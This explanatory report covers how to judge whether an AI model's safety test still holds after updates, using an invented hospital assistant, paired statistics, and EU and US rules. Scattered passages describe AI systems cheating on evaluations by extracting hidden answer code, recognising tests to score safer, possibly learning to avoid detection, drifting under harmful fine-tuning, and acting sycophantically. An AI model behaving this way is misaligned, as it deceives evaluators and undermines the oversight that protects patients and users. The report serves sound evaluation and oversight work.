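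Monitoring can also fail to raise an alarm when the system has changed. Suppose Larch's developer accidentally switches off the filter that blocks questions about poisons. The reply to "x" won't change, because the weights are the same and the filter never reacted to "x". Faults that affect few requests can be missed as well. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, an hourly check will reach that server about once every five days, too rarely to stand out from ordinary variation.

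A provider that wanted to avoid detection could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them from an unchanged model. It could also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. This made one-token checks more expensive, though the change may have had nothing to do with monitoring.

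An alarm is still a good reason to run a safety test early, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method this way. The hospital would send "x" every hour for a few cents a year and repeat the refusal test when the log probabilities jump. It should also regularly send a few harmful requests, because they pass through the filter.

Monitoring that begins in September can show only whether Larch has changed since September. To allow a comparison with the model tested in March, the evaluator would have had to record Larch's log probabilities or its answers to border inputs during the test and include them in the report. This would have added very little to the cost. But if the evaluator published the prompts, the developer could keep those answers the same even if the model changed, so it would be safer to give some of the prompts only to customers or a regulator.

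### Contract terms and reasons for silence

A provider's terms may discourage outsiders from running these checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Of these, only Cohere mentions it explicitly, barring use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI explicitly prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it discloses more about numerical precision than the other hosts do.

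Six is therefore a cautious count. A hospital that checks Larch's refusals isn't building a competing model, and Larch's developer might not object. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a hospital or a university. But a researcher who could lose access to a model has a reason not to test it, even if the provider would probably never enforce the clause. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by people who publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

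Providers have several reasons not to announce every change. Large services change constantly, and a complete list would make the few changes that matter hard to find. A detailed description of a new filter could help attackers get around it. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter rules because these would raise compliance costs, expose them to audits and leave them less free to make changes. A host that quantizes a model to save money also has a commercial reason not to disclose it. Providers may also not know that something has changed. In early August 2025, Anthropic had not yet discovered the routing fault.

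Most of these reasons don't justify disclosing nothing. Together AI publishes the precision of its models, and Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog, so at least some disclosure is practical. A provider could record the date it changed a filter without describing the attack that prompted the change. Abraham and Bucknall would require such a record for changes to filters, system prompts and other components around the model. The hospital would then know from the date alone that its March refusal result predates the current filter.

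## How to compare two versions with the same test

Suppose Larch's developer releases a new snapshot in August, and the hospital can still request the one from March. Before it switches, the hospital can run the same prompts on both and compare their failures. The difference in scores will reflect any real change in the model, chance, and sometimes changes to the test.

### What zero failures show

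The hospital starts with 300 questions about medicines and counts every dangerous answer as a failure. The March snapshot has no failures, but its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If its answers are independent, the chance that it passes all 300 questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent.

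The August snapshot gives dangerous answers to three of the same questions. If the two snapshots were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and all three would come from the same snapshot a quarter of the time. The usual standard for statistical significance is a chance below 5 per cent, so this difference isn't significant. But the upper bound on the August snapshot's failure rate is 2.6 per cent, or more than one dangerous answer in 40.

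"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean "no difference". Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a simpler treatment works as well as the standard one. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a result can fall short of significance merely because the trial was too small. A developer that wanted to report no significant difference between two versions could make that result more likely by using fewer prompts.

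### Ruling out an unacceptable rise

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The hospital first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the smallest rise in the failure rate that it would consider unacceptable. It then assumes that the new version is at least that much worse and looks for evidence against the assumption. If F is the failure rate, the two possibilities are:

Assumed at the start: F(new) − F(old) ≥ Δ

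Accepted if the evidence is strong enough: F(new) − F(old) < Δ

The new version passes if the 95 per cent upper bound on the difference is below Δ. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical studies, describes the recommended check of calculating a two-sided 90 per cent confidence interval and looking at the end nearer the margin. A pass means only that the rise is probably smaller than Δ. As Axelsson points out, a treatment can be measurably worse than the standard one and still pass if the difference is too small to matter.

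If both versions fail at a true rate of p, and the hospital tests each on a separate sample of n prompts, it needs roughly:

n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.645 + 0.842)² / Δ²

The 1.645 gives a version that is worse by Δ at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives an equally safe version an 80 per cent chance. With failure rates near 1 per cent, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 1,225 prompts per version. Ruling out a rise of half a point takes four times as many, or about 4,900.

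In March, Larch failed 2 per cent of the 500 requests in its refusal test, which was 3 percentage points better than the pass mark. At that failure rate, about 270 requests per version would be enough to rule out a 3-point rise in failures, but ruling out a one-point rise would take about 2,400. A test that is large enough to show that a new version still passes may therefore be much too small to show that it is as safe as the old one.

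No formula gives the right margin. Axelsson says researchers should base it on evidence and on what a difference would mean for patients, and should report their reasons. Even a one-point margin can be too wide. If Larch gives dangerous advice about medicines 1 per cent of the time, a one-point rise doubles the number of dangerous answers.

A margin that is reasonable for one update can also allow a large decline over several. If the hospital compares each new snapshot only with the one before, Larch's failure rate could rise by 0.9 points five times, from 1 per cent to 5.5, without exceeding a one-point margin. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. Bio-creep was common under simple policies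 that put no limit on mistakes over the whole series of updates, such as comparing each update with the version first approved or with the latest approved version.

Even a good test makes mistakes if the hospital uses it often enough. With a 5 per cent error rate, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten unacceptable updates will pass. Feng and colleagues reduced bio-creep by controlling the number of bad approvals across the series, and they could still approve good updates without a substantial loss of ability. Their simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, which the hospital can't count on. The hospital can at least compare every new snapshot with both the March one and the one now in use.

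### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

The figure of 1,225 assumes separate samples. If both snapshots answer the same prompts, the hospital can also see which answers changed. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts:

| | August answer safe | August answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| March answer safe | 910 | 40 |
| March answer unsafe | 30 | 20 |

The number of unsafe answers rose from 50 to 60, so the failure rate moved by one point, but 70 answers changed. The statistician McNemar showed in 1947 that only these 70 matter for deciding whether the rate has really changed. If it hasn't, about half of them should have gone each way. Let b be the number that became unsafe and c the number that became safe. Then:

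z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 30) / √70 ≈ 1.2

Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 23 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 2.4. The hospital can't conclude that the August snapshot is worse, but it can't rule out a one-point rise either.

Now suppose only 14 answers had changed, with 12 becoming unsafe and 2 becoming safe. The totals would still be 50 and 60, but z would be 2.7, which is fairly strong evidence that the new snapshot is worse. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell these cases apart.

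Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise because the same prompts tend to be hard for both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends that developers publish the paired differences with their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice. Even with pairing, detecting a small change takes many prompts. If 7 per cent of answers change between snapshots, as in the hospital's example, a test would need about 4,300 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true one-point rise.

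In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used an exact form of McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model had made it less accurate. With about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points. They also ran an unchanged model twice with the same command, and 1.31 per cent of its scores changed. Using different hardware or serving software raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent. Some of the hospital's 70 changes could therefore be noise, and the hospital can estimate how many by running the March snapshot twice.

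The number of changed answers doesn't show whether a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues found that two ways of compressing the same model changed 8.7 and 9.0 per cent of its scores, but only the second made it clearly less accurate. They suggest saving money by leaving out questions whose scores rarely change, which nearly halved one test while keeping most of the useful questions. Leaving out questions is riskier for safety tests, since retraining could make a model comply with a request it had always refused.

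### What the average hides

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer, abstain or ask for help, measures behavioural drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. In the hospital's example, with safe and unsafe answers as the outcomes, drift is 7 per cent. *RADE* treats the changed requests as cases to inspect, because some changes may be improvements. The measure misses changes within an outcome. If both snapshots answer a question about a drug, but only the August one gives the wrong dose, recording both responses as "answered" won't show the difference.

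Suppose the hospital sorts its 70 changed answers by subject. Of the 100 prompts about medicines, 25 became unsafe and 1 became safe. Of the other 900, 15 became unsafe and 29 became safe. Larch has become much worse on medicines, where mistakes do the most harm, and slightly better on everything else. Neither change can be seen from the one-point rise in the total.

Checking more subjects makes a false alarm more likely. If the hospital checks 20, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 20 and investigate only results that chance would produce less than 0.25 per cent of the time. The medicines result easily meets this standard, because chance would produce it less than once in a million comparisons.

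Comparing six versions with each other involves 15 pairs, so one pair may well differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analysed six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claiming one model beats another requires both a paired comparison and a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

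A laboratory checks its scales against known weights before relying on them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this idea to tests of how a model tends to behave, using two openly available models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, and a tester can switch this off, while Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly.

The test covers three tendencies. Thirty questions ask whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs, and another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The remaining 35 items are harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another AI model classifies the replies. Six wordings of one question are not six independent pieces of evidence, so Kaplan analyzes the 180 prompts on self-interest as 30 questions. The evaluator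 who tried three wordings of each request on Larch should likewise treat them as one request.

Kaplan first checked whether the test found differences where there were none. Each version of a model answered every prompt twice, and he compared the two sets of answers. Their self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, even though the model hadn't changed. Across 40 versions, the 95 per cent interval wrongly indicated a difference twice, as often as expected by chance.

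He then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful from none to all. His baseline was a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content. Correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original model, he would have wrongly attributed part of this effect to the harmful advice.

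Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The AI classifier accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better classifier. However, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions on self-interest, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. On the harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points.

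When Kaplan found no clear change, he reported how large a change was still possible. Fine-tuning on correct advice changed Llama's self-interest score by −2.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −8.6 to +4.2. Any drift was therefore probably smaller than 8.6 points, but the result doesn't rule drift out.

Kaplan also saw an average hide a change in a preliminary run covering seven tendencies. Fully harmful training had no detectable effect on the overall score, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. He wrote new questions for the main experiment, because a tendency chosen for its large change in one run often changes less in the next.

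#### A change that reasoning hid

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table shows how many points their self-interest scores moved from the baseline. A negative number means the model showed good behavior less often.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
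| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a model trained on answers that were three-quarters harmful scored within about 3 points of one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the baseline. It also gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning off, but only 2 per cent with it on. Its measured internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share of the training answers grew, which supports the view that the training had changed the model even though its scores with reasoning on barely showed it.

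A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75 per cent version, the drop shrank from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points after 256 tokens. The model didn't seem to be planning to mislead anyone, since less than 2 per cent of replies had bad reasoning followed by a good answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Or reasoning may bring back the effects of the model's original safety training. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

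A comparison with reasoning on may not apply if the hospital later turns reasoning off to get faster answers, so the hospital should run both snapshots in both settings.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to commercial models. Kaplan tested two small models and changed them with training data chosen to cause harm. He didn't test closed models or any developer's own updates, and most of the shares of harmful responses are each based on a single training run. His method of checking the test applies more readily to other models than the size of the effect does, because a hospital or evaluator can run the same snapshot twice whatever model it uses.

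### When the test changes between versions

A fair comparison also needs the same test and the same grader. Suppose the evaluator replaces Larch's grader in July with a stricter one. The March snapshot scored 98 per cent with the old grader and the August snapshot scores 96 per cent with the new one, so Larch seems to have dropped two points. But if the evaluator kept the March answers and they score 95 per cent when regraded with the new grader, the August snapshot is one point better.

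Kaplan argues that a grader needn't be perfect, because its errors cancel if they affect both versions equally. That is a good argument for changing nothing between the two tests, but it doesn't apply to errors that affect one version more than the other.

METR made such an error in calculating time horizons. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

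P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that a penalty in its software had made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction on 3 March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less. If a new model's horizon fell from 10 hours to 8 while its predecessor's stayed at 2, the apparent improvement would shrink from fivefold to fourfold, although neither model had changed.

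Other reasonable choices can change the result as much as the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Better performance can even lower the horizon. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours because a steeper curve now fitted the data better. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations. It had expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026). Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and used estimates for the other 26.

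#### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Some tests contain tasks that even a perfect model would fail. SWE-bench Verified uses automated checks to grade a model's fixes for 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious faults. Some checks required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others tested for features that the description didn't include.

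OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the share of faulty tasks is probably lower across all 500. The audit still implies that at least 16 per cent of the whole set is faulty. If two versions both fail the faulty tasks, their scores drop equally, but a version that saw the answers in training has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from the software's release notes.

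OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too.

The software around a test can also change scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page keeps a dated list of changes to how the test is run, including an upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the models' tools and working environment. The token limits also changed, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the set-up a new version number, retested key models and stopped showing older results in its main graph. Someone who compared an old model's January score with a new model's March score would have credited the new model with some of the gain from the upgrade.

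#### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

If one version cheats, the scoring rules can matter more than any of the above. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

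| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. An older version that rarely cheated would get similar results under all three rules, so the new model could seem slightly better or many times better depending on the rule used. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly better than the best existing models at software and research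 tasks.

An evaluator comparing two versions should score both by the same rule and report their cheating rates separately. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these need to stay the same too.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer model can also get a better safety score by recognising the test. Suppose two snapshots of Larch each answer 6 per cent of harmful requests when they take them for real, and 1 per cent when they recognise a test. If a is the share of test prompts that a snapshot recognises, its measured failure rate is:

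F = a · 1% + (1 − a) · 6%

An old snapshot that recognises 10 per cent of the prompts as tests scores 5.5 per cent. A new one that recognises half of them scores 3.5 per cent, an apparent improvement of 2 percentage points, though both are equally unsafe with real users. The effect could also hide a decline in safety. If the new snapshot answered 8 per cent of the harmful requests it took for real, it would score 4.5 per cent and still look safer than the old one. Neither adding prompts nor pairing would correct this error.

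Kaplan measured how often Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested. The original model and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11 to 15 per cent of prompts. The rate rose to 34 per cent after training on risky financial advice. It reached 75 per cent when he gave the original model 100 harmful medical exchanges to read before each question. The rate can therefore differ enough between two versions or set-ups to make a comparison of their scores doubtful.

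These mentions didn't appear to explain Kaplan's results. The condition with the 75 per cent rate showed no change in self-interest, and answers to the questions that looked most like tests didn't shift more than answers to the others. But he chose which words to count after seeing the data, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. He also cites conflicting evidence from other researchers. One team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, while another found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

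According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to judge Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't publish a rate, so a later evaluator can't tell whether the model's successor recognises tests more or less often.

The hospital can reduce the problem by using prompts that resemble its patients' real questions and by recording how often each snapshot mentions a test. It shouldn't simply discard the answers that mention one. Harmful requests looked the most like tests in Kaplan's study, so discarding those answers could remove many of the prompts that matter most.

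A large improvement in behaviour can be a reason to look more closely. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more concerned, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that finding out whether they have requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

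## Which changes call for a new test, and how much of one

The hospital can compare Larch's March and August snapshots at any time, but each comparison takes time, and someone has to decide which updates need one. For the largest models, laws and codes of practice now address who decides and by when. Most describe the changes that call for a new test with words like "material" or "substantial", and few give a number.

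### What the EU counts as the same model

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties, including model evaluations, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

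The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run and including everything its provider does to it afterwards. Larch's March and August snapshots therefore count as one model under the guidelines. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still keep assessing it throughout its life, so the March result doesn't automatically cover the August snapshot.

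A different rule applies when an outside company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the original training compute. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer's own updates, so it isn't a general test of when an update matters.

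Suppose Larch has 400 billion weights and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵. The hospital fine-tunes it on 20,000 appointment letters of 500 tokens each. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about one five-millionth of the original training compute. If the hospital can't find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The hospital's fine-tuning is still about 140,000 times smaller than that lower figure.

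The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The threshold for becoming a provider is a poor guide to safety, since a small amount of training changed GPT-4o's behaviour in the insecure-code experiment, but it may be a sensible way to avoid burdening thousands of small companies.

The European Commission says its guidelines don't bind providers, but that it will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines don't always settle who modified a model. For example, if the hospital fine-tunes Larch through the developer's API, the developer still controls the weights, which the Commission says may be an important factor.

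### When a developer must reassess

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

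A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for example after further training, access to new tools or more computing power at run time
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
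- a new finding that casts doubt on the tests, or much better testing methods.

An update to the report requires a full risk assessment, but the developer needn't repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. This is close to Reynolds's position that an update requires re-examining only the inferences it affects. If the developer changed the model on purpose, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the developer sends an interim report without delay.

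Even without a known problem, a developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The exceptions are when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same, or when a more capable model is less than a month away. A pinned snapshot could qualify for the first exception even though attackers may have learned new ways around its safeguards. The developer would then have to notice the attacks and recognise them as grounds for an update.

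Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests at points they choose and justify. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to meet this requirement. Its imaginary developer runs light tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving new teams access to it. Testing at each doubling is stricter than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's old rule. METR doesn't present these choices as recommendations, and it leaves a blank where the developer should justify them.

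### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed, which it calls the safe reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full process, but a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

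The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Third, the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

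A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it doesn't need the six-month update either. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

This rule follows the first view's argument and has the same weakness. A developer must run tests to show that capability hasn't risen, but for behaviour it only has to be unaware of any dangerous difference. OpenAI was unaware of any serious problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update because it hadn't tested for one. The Code does say that developers should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, so a developer that deliberately avoided looking for differences would have a weak defence. Requiring a short paired test of behaviour as well would be safer.

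### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

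SB 53 therefore lets developers set their own threshold but requires them to publish it. Outsiders can then criticise a threshold that is too high, or point out that a developer didn't follow it. The law requires developers to report on their assessments but doesn't prescribe particular tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

Illinois adds annual audits from 2028. These don't depend on the developer admitting that a change was substantial, but they may come late. At the rate DeepSeek updated deepseek-chat, a developer would release about six versions between audits.

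| Rule | What counts as a change | Who decides | What must be done | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, for outside modifiers | As an indication, training with more than a third of the original compute | The modifier, subject to the Commission's enforcement | Take on a provider's duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks if the model has systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report | Before releasing a deliberate change; otherwise in a reasonable time, with a six-month limit for top models |
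| California, SB 53 | A new model or a substantial modification | The developer, by its published criteria | Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | The developer | Much as in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | No change needed | The calendar | Undergo an audit | Every year from 2028 |

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

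In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms like "material change" give too little guidance, and that existing rules apply mainly to the model's weights, while users interact with a larger system. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger requires the provider to do a full re-evaluation. It applies when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation. It applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated distance. One way to measure this distance is to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the earlier and later lists. A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around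 the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the routing of requests. The provider must then record the change publicly within a fixed period.

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and don't try to settle how to calibrate them. For Larch, a regulator might require a full re-evaluation if refusals fell by 3 percentage points, and a log entry within ten days of any filter change. These figures are invented, and the right ones would depend on the harm at stake and on how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed.

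The component trigger is the easiest to enforce, because the provider knows when it has replaced a filter. The other two can be detected only by running a test, so a fall in refusals can't trigger a full re-evaluation if nobody runs the safety tests after an update. The proposal would work better if every logged change to a component also led to a short behavioural test.

A drift alarm should probably also prompt more than a documentation update. A note to customers might have been enough when GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code in 2023. But the change that made GPT-4o flatter its users also altered how the model answered, and it might have barely affected scores on capability and refusal tests. A drift alarm could have detected that change and still required only a note.

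#### Training for the trigger tests

A provider that knows which tests trigger a re-evaluation has an incentive to make its model pass them. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for these tests while the model's behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests or giving private tests to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

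Private tests can also reveal the problem. Suppose Larch refuses 99 per cent of 500 public requests and 93 per cent of 500 equally difficult private ones. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the developer has probably trained on the public requests or very similar ones. The regulator should then rely on the private result. It would need new private requests after a few rounds of testing, since a provider that answers them through its own API can keep a copy.

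Outsiders also need permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal protection for good-faith testing that would cover anyone who met its conditions. The European Commission's Code already offers narrower protection. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. These developers also normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

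### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with software updates for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device that uses AI. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. Other changes may need a new review.

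For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the retrained version if it finds at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans. The manufacturer knows the test before retraining and can't switch to an easier one after seeing the results.

The method suits this program because the program has one intended use and experts can usually agree whether a scan shows bleeding. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which have no agreed right answer. Its developer can't describe the effects of retraining nearly as well in advance. Unlike the brain-scan program, a chatbot also faces attackers who keep changing their methods, so a fixed set of test attacks agreed in January may reveal little about its safety by June.

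General-purpose models also lack the initial approval that such a plan depends on. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office receives the report by the time of release. The Code's closest equivalent to the plan is a requirement that the developer describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some warning, but it doesn't commit the developer to particular tests or pass marks.

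A change plan could still work for the hospital's own service, which has a much narrower purpose than Larch. The hospital and its supplier could agree in advance on which changes the supplier may make, which tests each change needs, and which test results would block it.

### Six changes to one assistant

Suppose Larch's developer also runs the hospital's assistant, has signed the EU Code, and is large enough that California's strictest duties apply to it. It makes six changes, one after another. The table labels the four premises of the hospital's safety claim measurement (the test was valid), score (the result was good enough), system (the system in use is the one tested) and conditions (the conditions of use resemble those of the test).

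The entries are the author's own application of the rules to an invented case, not official guidance. The last column includes Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, which is not law.

| Change | Premises reopened | Smallest adequate re-test | Rules that would require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt limits answers to 80 words | System, conditions | Medicines questions and harmful requests under both prompts | Proposal: log entry. Code: reassessment only if the effect on risk is material |
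| A filter becomes less strict after complaints | System, score | Known attacks and close variations, and harmless questions, by every route patients use | Proposal: log entry. Code: reassessment before release if the case for acceptable risk relied on the filter |
| The developer stores the weights at lower precision | System | The same prompts on both versions, in each language patients use | Proposal: nothing unless tests show a shift. Code: reassessment only if the effect on risk is material |
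| Larch can read web pages and cancel appointments | All four | Prompt-injection tests and trial cancellations on dummy records; dangerous-capability tests if the tools could help | Proposal: log entry. Code: reassessment before release if the effect on risk is material |
| The developer fine-tunes Larch on 20,000 appointment letters | System | A broad sample of refusal, honesty and medicines tests, and a short capability check | Code: reassessment before release if the effect on risk is material. SB 53: a report if the developer's criteria count it as substantial |
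| A new base model replaces the old one | All four | The full set of tests, with some new questions | Code: full assessment and a Model Report before release. SB 53 and RAISE: a transparency report |

The rules are clearest about the new base model, which is also hard to overlook. For the other five changes, the main legal duties depend on whether the developer judges the effect to be material, and the developer often can't judge this well without running the test in the third column.

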